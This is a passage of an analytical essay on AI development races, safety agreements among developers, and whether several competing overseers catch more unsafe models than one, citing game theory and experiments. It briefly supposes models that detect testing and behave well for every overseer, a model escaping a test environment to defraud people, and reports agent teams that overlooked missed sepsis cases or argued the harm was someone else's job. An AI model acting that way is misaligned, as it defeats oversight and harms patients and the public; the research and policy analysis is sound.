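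When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader may pause to let it catch up, race for a while before pausing, or never pause.

Whether this restraint can last depends on the hazard, the rate at which a disaster would occur past the limit. Suppose the hazard is constant and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Developing at top speed adds 2 to a firm's own rate of profit growth and subtracts 1 from its rival's. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth is higher by 0.5, half of 2 − 1. If only one slows to safety's pace, its profit growth falls by 1, half of 2.

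- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth the risk even when both firms do it, so they can't sustain restraint from a tie at the safety limit.
- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither gains by slowing against a rival that always races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above 1, a firm would slow down even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

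Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If safety advances at three quarters of top speed, the two cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. More patient firms also find restraint easier when the hazard grows the further they go past the limit, because they give more weight to the dangers they would reach later.

In the middle range, firms can sustain restraint if each knows that racing would make its rival race too. Hidden capabilities weaken this threat. Suppose a firm's new models stay secret for six months, until it deploys them. If it secretly develops at full speed while its rival goes at half speed, it will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. The rival can then race too, but that won't erase the lead.

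When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the agreement therefore fails if the delay exceeds a certain length. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain restraint however long the delay, but below the lower cutoff even a very short delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by tracking a developer's internal progress.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model set their precautions once and can't respond to each other. When developers can respond, the same information may help them hold back.

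Even then, it may not be enough if developers distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can never restart once they stop, and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop.

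### From two developers to five

One of these results does extend to five developers. If stopping is permanent and everyone sees it immediately, a developer left racing alone would rather stop once capability passes a certain level. The second-to-last developer therefore knows that the last will follow if it stops, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument holds for any number of firms. Their model of firms that can pause and resume covers only two.

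The more developers there are, the harder it is to count on all of them to show restraint. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so one holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. If each rival has a 90% chance of matching a developer's restraint, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do falls from 90% with one rival to 66% with four. Partial restraint is more useful if every developer adds to the danger. This is the case in Gan's model, where one of three developers slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

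Punishing a developer that breaks the agreement is also harder in a larger group. In theory, patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain almost any agreement by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. But Barrett points out that this may not work with three or more players if they can renegotiate.

Suppose, for example, that the five developers in the game play it repeatedly and one skips its safety work. The other four could refuse to do theirs until the offender has done a round of safety work alone. They would gain 0.4 each in that round, but 1 each if they forgave the offender immediately, so the offender can expect to be forgiven. With only three developers, the two punishers would gain 0.4 each by punishing and 0.2 each by forgiving, so the threat is believable.

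The five could instead agree that only two of them will stop work as punishment. Those two would gain 1.2 each during the punishment round, so they would not want to end it early. But the other two innocent developers would keep working, and their gain would drop from 1 to 0.2. A model with two firms can't show this problem because it has no bystanders.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that having few developers makes it easier to find partners and observe violations, but each deal still has to be negotiated and verified. If every pair of developers had to check each other, two developers would need one arrangement, three would need three, and five would need ten. A shared overseer could cover the same five with five arrangements.

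### Pledges that bind only when enough developers sign

A pledge with a minimum-participation clause binds nobody until a set number of parties have signed. Hassabis's answer amounts to a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

The clause makes it safer to sign early. In the five-developer game, a developer that did the safety work alone would lose 0.6, but with a threshold of three, it doesn't have to do the work until two others have signed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, lists five things that help AI companies cooperate: having little to lose if others don't reciprocate, trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from failing to, and little advantage from cheating.

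A threshold of five raises the total from 3 to 5 if everyone believes that the agreement will collapse unless all five developers sign. Each developer then gains 1 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all five sign.

But suppose one refuses. The other four could follow the clause and gain nothing, or go ahead without the fifth and gain 0.6 each. If they go ahead, the holdout gains 1.6, more than the 1 it would have gained by signing. A threshold of four fails in the same way. After one refusal, the remaining three would still gain 0.2 each by going ahead, and the holdout would gain 1.2 instead of 0.6. The threat to abandon the agreement is credible only with a threshold of three, because the remaining two would lose 0.2 each by going ahead.

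The clause can help an agreement grow beyond three members only if the threshold is hard for developers to change. Companies can amend a voluntary pledge whenever they like, while a law that takes effect only when other countries pass matching ones would be harder to rewrite. Even treaties can change, though. Barrett notes that countries renegotiated the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, several times in a decade.

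A high threshold can also mean a long wait, with no obligations in the meantime. By January 2000, more than two years after negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 84 countries had signed it but only 22 had become full parties, and it still wasn't in force.

Members can also penalize outsiders. The Montreal Protocol's members threatened to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. Barrett thinks the threat was believable mainly because production would otherwise have moved to those countries. In the developer game, an outsider saves 1 by not joining and gives up 0.4 of safety, for a net gain of 0.6. Once three developers have joined, any penalty on outsiders larger than that gain would therefore bring in the other two.

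Developers might struggle to impose such a penalty on each other, but a government could impose one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making insurance compulsory for frontier developers, with the insurer acting as the industry's central safety body. No developer could then avoid the rules by refusing to join, however many developers there were.

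## Why several overseers can catch more or less than one

A compulsory insurer would give every developer the same overseer but leave nobody to notice the insurer's mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for having more than one body do the same job in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft.

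Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that enough unreliable parts can form a system as reliable as one likes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau explains that this may be affordable, since it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". The blog's own example is rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and nobody could tell how excessive that was until SpaceX built a rocket that cost under $100 million to launch.

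A lone overseer that approves a dangerous model may not discover its mistake until the model does harm. If a second overseer objects to the same model, both know immediately that one of them is wrong.

### The formula and the combining rule

Suppose m overseers check a model, and each has a probability p of catching a fault. If their checks are independent, so that one overseer's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all of them miss the fault is (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore

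1 − (1 − p)^m

If each overseer independently catches half of all unsafe models, two together catch 75%, three catch 87.5% and four catch almost 94%. Each extra overseer catches half of the unsafe models the others missed, so the gains shrink. The third overseer adds 12.5 percentage points and the fourth about 6.

However, noticing a fault doesn't always stop a release, so the same three overseers, working equally hard, can make oversight much better or much worse depending on the approval rule. If all three must approve a model, one objection blocks it, and 12.5% of unsafe models get through. If approval from any one of them is enough, a developer that can try each overseer in turn gets 87.5% of its unsafe models through, compared with 50% if there were only one overseer.

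The stricter rule also blocks more safe models. If each overseer wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, the results are:

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 50% | 90% |
| Three, all must approve | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Three, two must approve | 50% | 97.2% |
| Three, any one may approve | 87.5% | 99.9% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when the stricter rule is better. With two overseers, the rules give different results only when one approves and the other objects, so the choice between them depends on whether models with a split verdict are worth releasing. If nine in ten models are safe, the error rates in the table imply that 16.2% of all models are safe but get a split verdict, and 5% are unsafe and get one. Requiring both approvals is then better if an unsafe release does more than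 about 3.2 times as much harm as a safe release does good. If 99 in 100 models are safe, the threshold rises to about 36 times. Both thresholds are low when the danger is something like help with a biological attack.

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, also extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error. A space agency can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one, and duplication that protects against one mistake can make the other more likely.

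Adding overseers can also weaken a regime if the number of approvals required stays fixed. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) showed that a larger committee is then more likely to accept any given proposal. If two approvals are enough, five overseers would release 81% of unsafe models, compared with 50% for three. Requiring four approvals out of five would cut that to 19% and still release 92% of safe models, so the five would do better than a single overseer on both counts. In principle, enough fallible reviewers in the right arrangement can make nearly perfect decisions, and cost is the only obstacle.

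### Shopping for a good rating

A developer that tries three overseers in turn can get most of its unsafe models approved, even if no overseer is corrupt or lazy. Economists have studied this problem mainly in credit ratings, where the seller of an investment pays an agency to rate it.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models rating agencies that are all honest and right on average. The seller can see several ratings and publish the highest. Suppose an investment deserves 50 points, and each agency is equally likely to give it 40 or 60. One agency's rating averages 50, but the better of two averages 55 and the best of three 57.5. If the investment is simple, so that agencies give it either 48 or 52, the best of three averages only 51.5. Shopping raises the published rating more when an investment is complex, because honest agencies disagree more about it.

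Buyers who know that a seller shopped around for its rating can discount that rating, so the bias matters most when buyers take ratings at face value. An AI developer's customers may have little reason to discount a favourable safety rating even if they know the developer shopped around for it, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, models rating agencies that can also be dishonest. An agency can attract business by inflating its ratings, but it risks its reputation if the investment fails. Agencies are more tempted to inflate ratings when many buyers are trusting and failures are unlikely, as in a boom. Two agencies can serve the market worse than one, because the seller can shop between them for a better rating. Researchers have measured leniency towards paying customers in credit ratings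 and in smog checks on cars.

Frontier AI seems to have the features that make shopping for favorable evaluations worthwhile. Evaluators can honestly disagree about what a test result means, and because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could keep its good reputation for years. Requiring developers to publish every evaluation they commission would stop them from hiding unfavorable ones. This would remove the bias in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, but verifiers could still be lenient with a client to win its next contract.

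### When overseers rely on each other

Even when every overseer must approve a model, adding overseers can reduce the share of unsafe models caught if each relies on the others to check. Suppose each of three overseers would catch 50% of unsafe models alone but only 20% when it knows that two others are checking. Together they would catch 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, which is less than one would catch alone. Each would have to catch about 20.6% for the three to match a single overseer.

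Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes university documents that went through a series of reviewers and sometimes still came out with glaring errors, because everyone assumed that somebody else would read them carefully. The author, a former department head, stresses that this was the exception. He also suggests that one reason American courts review ordinary economic laws only lightly is to stop legislators from relying on judges to fix bad laws.

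Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when the effort lost by adding checkers outweighs the benefit of having more of them. In the model, each checker bears the burden of its own effort, and all of them suffer the same penalty if a fault gets past everyone. As the team grows, each checker misses more faults. Whether the whole team misses more depends on how quickly the effort required rises as a checker becomes more careful. If each halving of a checker's miss rate takes the same additional effort, adding checkers makes no difference. A larger team does better if each halving takes more additional effort than the last, and worse if it takes less.

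Several overseers evaluating an AI model could find more flaws than one would, or fewer. The last few flaws are probably the hardest to find, which favours a larger team. But an evaluator may have to spend a lot of time getting access and learning how a developer's systems work before it finds anything, after which further tests take little effort. Several overseers that each stop before finishing this groundwork could do worse than one that completes it.

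Cheng's result depends on the shared penalty. If each overseer were penalized for its own misses even when another overseer caught the fault, it would have no reason to do less as others joined.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who chooses how many agencies to give a task. The agencies choose how hard to work, and their aims may differ from the politician's. When they do, having several agencies can help. But duplication helps less if even one agency's aims are close to the politician's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the work to the others. A politician who can take the task away from an agency may not need duplicates at all.

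For AI, this suggests that a second verifier is most valuable when a government doubts that any verifier shares its aims, perhaps because all of them depend on developers' fees. Adding verifiers helps less when the government already has one it trusts or can easily dismiss one it distrusts.

### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could reduce security through shirking, common-cause failure or overconfidence.

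To illustrate shirking, Sagan imagined a guard who is 75% effective alone. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse comes from subtracting a fixed number of points. Bunn instead reduced each guard's effectiveness by a percentage. Putting their assumptions into the redundancy formula gives these results:

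| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding even a third guard does slight harm. Under Bunn's mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping, but the added benefit soon becomes small. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption is closest to the truth.

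Other effects could raise or lower the curve. According to Bunn, hiring in a hurry can lower the standard of recruits, and longer shifts can exhaust guards. But guards may run away if they expect to lose a fight, so a larger force may be more likely to stay and fight. A site with more guards can also require two people for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage.

AI overseers could face similar effects. Evaluators with the right skills are scarce, so new overseers might mostly recruit from existing ones. But an overseer may find it easier to stand up to a powerful developer when another has raised the same objection. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Researchers could test AI overseers in a similar way by planting known flaws in a model and seeing which overseers find them.

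#### Shared failures

Common-cause failure occurs when several checks fail for the same reason, such as a shared blind spot. Suppose 30% of unsafe models have a flaw that no existing test can reveal. Three overseers that each catch half of all unsafe models would then catch 68% together, instead of the 87.5% they would catch if their misses were independent, and no number of overseers could catch more than 70%. Models that can tell when they are being tested might create such a blind spot, because they could behave well for every overseer. A different method of checking would then help more than another overseer with the same tests.

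An added part can also cause a failure that brings down the whole system. A four-engine plane is less likely than a two-engine plane to lose all its power, but more likely to be destroyed by an engine fire. Sagan mainly worried that any guard might secretly be working for terrorists. Similarly, an overseer with full access to a model could leak it. If each overseer independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten overseers is 9.6%. This risk gives developers a legitimate reason to limit how many outsiders get full access, though they can also use it as an excuse.

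#### False confidence

Overconfidence, which Sagan calls overcompensation, means taking more risks because one feels protected. If outside testing halves the danger from each model and a developer responds by releasing twice as many, the total danger stays the same. In Gan's model, developers similarly speed up when safety research improves.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security force whose managers keep hiring guards until security reaches the level they want. Of Sagan's problems, only infiltration made the policy backfire by itself. The managers hired guards faster than they could supervise them, so security fell and they hired even more. Shirking made the force inefficient and the infiltration worse. Overconfidence did no damage by itself but left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators.

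The finding on shirking depends partly on the inputs. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so shirking couldn't reduce the force's effectiveness to zero, as it does with Sagan's numbers. Even so, a force 20% larger than normal would be weaker than a normal one, because each guard would be only 70% as effective. In the simulation, security recovered when managers expanded supervisory capacity along with the guard force. A government that licenses more verifiers would probably also need more people to supervise them.

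### The case for competing overseers

People who want overseers to compete mainly hope that competition will produce better and cheaper methods of oversight. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license several private regulators in the same field. Each company would have to choose one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which would encourage them to invent new methods, including ones that use AI.

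Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, see this as one way to make regulation adapt as AI changes. They also want insurers, auditors, large customers and investors to reward safer developers, but don't claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) turns the idea into a more detailed plan. A government commission would license technically expert private bodies that are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit the developers that opt in to its oversight once a year. A developer that passed would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) when users cause harm by misusing its models. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped from a test environment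 and defrauded people.

A single regulator tends to make its rules more complex and expensive over time, and Ball expects competition to limit this. Competing bodies could also try different methods, such as using AI agents to write tests or monitor developers. And they could specialise. One might set standards for freely downloadable models and another for robotics. Ball thinks such bodies would understand developers better than a government regulator.

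The argument for having several overseers is strong while evaluation methods are still immature. If a single overseer chooses a poor test, every developer takes it, and nobody has a better one to compare it with. If overseers use different tests, one may find a kind of flaw at its client that the others have missed at theirs. Once it publishes the finding, the others can look for the same flaw. Competition could therefore reduce the risk that oversight fails at every developer for the same reason, even if each developer has only one overseer.

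Competition among verifiers could also raise standards if customers care about those standards. Ball expects developers to rely heavily on their reputations when selling to companies in regulated industries, so a respected certificate could matter more to them than avoiding a fine. If those customers can tell a demanding verifier from a lenient one, the demanding one should gain business. But they may be unable to tell the difference, or may accept any certificate.

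#### Safeguards against leniency

Ball's main safeguard is the commission's power to revoke a verifier's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer certified by that verifier would then lose its legal protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax, since even careful ones would lose their protection if another client's poorly supervised model caused a disaster.

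The commission would also audit and relicense each body periodically. The legal protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To keep verifiers independent, Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their financial stakes in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience.

Revocation, like a fine, deters developers only if they think it likely enough. But Ball describes it as a blunt instrument for serious misconduct, so it may be rare.

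The small number of frontier developers creates another difficulty. If there were five developers and three verifiers, one verifier might certify three of the five, and the commission might hesitate to remove protection from most of the industry at once. If a lax verifier had only one client, no other developer would suffer from its mistakes, and the client might be happy with them.

The plan is voluntary, so a developer without a certificate could still release its models and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. If a lax verifier certified a careless developer, the developer would gain legal protection it hadn't earned and might then take less care than it would have without the plan.

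Checks can be strict even when developers can choose their verifier. Sah and Stiglitz also studied organisations that combine strict and permissive rules. Suppose a developer may use any of three verifiers, each of which approves a model only if all five of its reviewers agree. With the error rates used earlier, a developer that tried all three would get only 9% of its unsafe models approved, but 93% of its safe ones.

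That could take 15 independent reviews of a single model, which would be expensive. A verifier could also use fewer reviewers to cut its price and attract more customers. A public authority would therefore have to examine how each verifier reaches its decisions, not just whether it is qualified to make them.

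## Experiments with people and AI models in races and groups

The race models and the redundancy formula depend on assumptions about how people react to rivals and to colleagues doing the same job. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by putting people or AI models in simplified versions of these situations and recording their choices.

### People racing in pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a game based on the race models. Each person played a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe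 players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who played unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum therefore faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk, and one player's setback never hurt the other.

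In a nine-round race with the 60% maximum, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. Nine rounds is the average length under these rules. A player who always plays safe against a rival who always plays unsafe earns about 5 points, but would expect 27 by always playing unsafe too. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win, and it carries a risk of only 7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum. The maximum therefore makes little difference to a player who needs only a small lead.

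Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. People made unsafe moves 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

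The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added afterwards. The difference between this group and the 60% group may reflect risk or nationality, since 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically clear in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other traits and allowed for the influence of paired players on each other.

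Other findings came from searching the data for patterns, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. People were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had. Among players who were about level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. The type of analysis that the researchers had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the figure was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that settled into unsafe play early.

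The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe move. This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 cutoff if the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those in front were, if anything, more likely to make another.

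Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether a second or third rival makes people more reckless, or even whether one rival is worse than none. It does give some support to the idea behind a race to the bottom, that people respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves. With four rivals, more people could start the cycle, but a player might also react less to any one of them.

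### Language models in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five players. In the larger races, every player was a copy of the same small OpenAI model. The share of unsafe moves didn't rise steadily with the number of players:

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
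| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

In separate races between two players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe about 14% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55%. Pham and colleagues did not match these races to the larger ones, so GPT-5.4-nano's much higher rate with three players is weak evidence that adding a player increases unsafe play. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

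Adding players also lowered the payoff for playing safe, because the players split a fixed benefit each round. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 point in a race of two and a third of a point in a race of three, but loses 0.2 points in a race of five. The results therefore don't show how much of any change came from having more rivals and how much from the lower reward for safety.

Falling behind also affected the models differently. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, while GPT-5.4-nano's position made almost no difference to how it played. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

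Seven models played the two-player game, and their rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%. The human rate of 56% falls in the middle, but any resemblance to a single model is superficial. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people barely responded to the risk level. People also varied far more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races.

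It isn't clear that the models understood the game, since a model can make plausible moves without knowing who is ahead. When Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its unsafe play also ranged from 0% to about 33% when the researchers retold the same game as different stories. Qwen didn't take part in the larger races, and the models that did may have followed them better.

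### Games that varied the size of the group

Economists have varied the number of players in other games for decades. In a Cournot game, each player runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn the most in total if they all hold back, but each can gain by producing more while the others don't. A developer faces a similar temptation to speed up while its rivals keep to a safety agreement, although restraint in a Cournot game hurts customers instead of protecting them.

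Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran their own with two to five firms. Pairs of firms managed some collusion, three firms tended to produce the Nash equilibrium amount, and markets of four or five never colluded. More time doesn't seem to help four firms collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran the game for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually began to collude, but no market of four became permanently collusive.

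A simple example shows why larger groups have more trouble colluding. If the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing, two colluding firms would each produce 25 units and earn 1,250, and one that cheated could earn about 1,406, or 12.5% more. Four colluding firms would each produce 12.5 units and earn 625, and one that cheated could earn about 977, or 56% more.

Experiments with public-goods games have produced a different result. Each player divides tokens between a private account, where a token earns only that player 1 cent, and a group account, where it earns every member a smaller amount, such as 0.30 cents. This smaller return corresponds to g in the game with five developers.

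In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran 87 of these experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. With a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Still, by the last round, more than a third of the players in two groups of 100 were contributing nothing.

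This result could be questioned because most of the students played for course credit, and because the software counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing. Missed rounds were most common in groups of four with the lower return. But three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed even more than those that played for credit, and the groups of four behaved much like groups of four in an earlier experiment where everyone played for cash in one sitting.

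That earlier experiment, *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), also found that larger groups do worse when each member's return falls as the group grows. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) found that size can hurt even when the return stays the same. When the return was low, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four, as in the older work. When it was high, they contributed less, and pairs cooperated most. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton suggest that cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group, but that people also care about the total good a contribution does, which grows with the group and may matter more when cooperation is low.

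The Cournot and public-goods results differ largely because an extra player weakens the incentive to cooperate in a Cournot game but not in a public-goods game with a fixed return. A new Cournot firm takes a share of the same market, so each firm gets less from collusion and has more to gain by cheating. In a public-goods game with a fixed return of 0.30, contributing a token costs a player 0.70 cents whatever the group's size, while the total benefit rises from 1.2 cents in a group of 4 to 30 cents in a group of 100.

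Frontier developers probably face both situations. The contest to be first is closer to the Cournot game, since developers compete for the same customers and prize. Publishing a safety technique is closer to the public-goods game, because other developers can use the technique without taking it away from anyone. More developers could therefore make it harder to keep an agreement to slow down, without making developers less willing to share safety research. But if each developer's return from caution falls as the number of developers grows, as in the main version of Gan's model, Isaac and Walker's result suggests that they would cooperate less.

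### When responsibility is spread across a group

Overseers may do less when they know that others are watching too. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander intervention in emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom and then hear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

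If witnesses decide independently, the victim is about as likely to get help from five as from two. With two people who each have a 62% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 86%. With five people at 31% each, it is 84%, because the drop in each person's chance of helping roughly cancels the advantage of having more people. If overseers behaved the same way, a regime that paid for five would waste most of its money.

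In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in teams of AI agents, which did much worse than a single agent. The researchers asked Anthropic models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

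With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A single agent's good behaviour was therefore a poor predictor of how a team would behave.

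In the sepsis teams, agents tended to stick to their own parts. They were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't see that it was missing sick patients. Across the models, at least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the ordinary team runs. Agents that did notice were also less likely to fix it, and some argued that it wasn't a problem or was someone else's job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and lone agents, though the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't control them. On the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for 16%.

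Srinivasan and colleagues then tested changes to how the teams worked. This table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught on the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation on the second.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
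| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. Having a lead worked well on the sepsis task but had no clear effect on the recommender. Combining a lead with a document was the most reliable approach. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

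The agents were building a product, not overseeing someone else's, and the researchers compared only one agent with nine. The teams also divided the work, whereas several overseers might each examine the same model in full. The closest parallel in oversight is a regime in which one body tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, another tests whether it can help with biological weapons, and a third reads the developer's safety framework. Each could do its job properly while nobody judged whether the model was safe to release. Making one of them responsible for that judgment would address the problem while keeping the other two.

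The lead may also benefit from some independence. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote more ethical proposals than a lone agent did when they had an ethics lead who had authority over them but stood outside the usual chain of command.

### From the laboratory to companies and regulators

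Experiments like these are better at showing how people respond to a situation than at predicting how often a company would do the same. A player in the race game could lose a few pounds without hurting anyone else, while a frontier developer could gain billions and put the public at risk. A developer's decisions also pass through executives, lawyers and boards. Fernández Domingos and Han list the lack of harm to others as a limitation. A more useful race experiment would vary the number of rivals while keeping each player's payoffs comparable, and would let one player's disaster hurt everyone.

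Professional experience and communication may also weaken the effect of the number of players. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues in which two firms colluded more often than three when players couldn't communicate, but the difference was not significant among managers. The heads of AI companies are managers who can communicate, so four developers may have a better chance of restraint than four students who can't.

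Language models are poor substitutes for company executives because their choices depend so much on a line in the prompt. But AI agents already do real work, and the experiments with agent teams are direct evidence about that work. If a verifier used a team of agents to test a new model, the team could fail in the way Srinivasan and colleagues describe, and the verifier could try the same remedies.

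None of the experiments included an overseer whose income depended on the company it checked. Laboratory games could add one, but evidence from real inspectors already exists, including a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

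## What happened when inspectors and regulators competed in other industries

Under Gujarat's usual system, factories choose and pay their own pollution auditors, and they have dozens of audit firms to choose from. Smog checks and credit ratings work similarly. When inspectors in such a market are lenient, it could be because there are so many of them or because the companies they inspect choose and pay them. A government can change either condition without changing the other. For example, it could license a single AI verifier that developers pay, or license several and assign them to developers itself.

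### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

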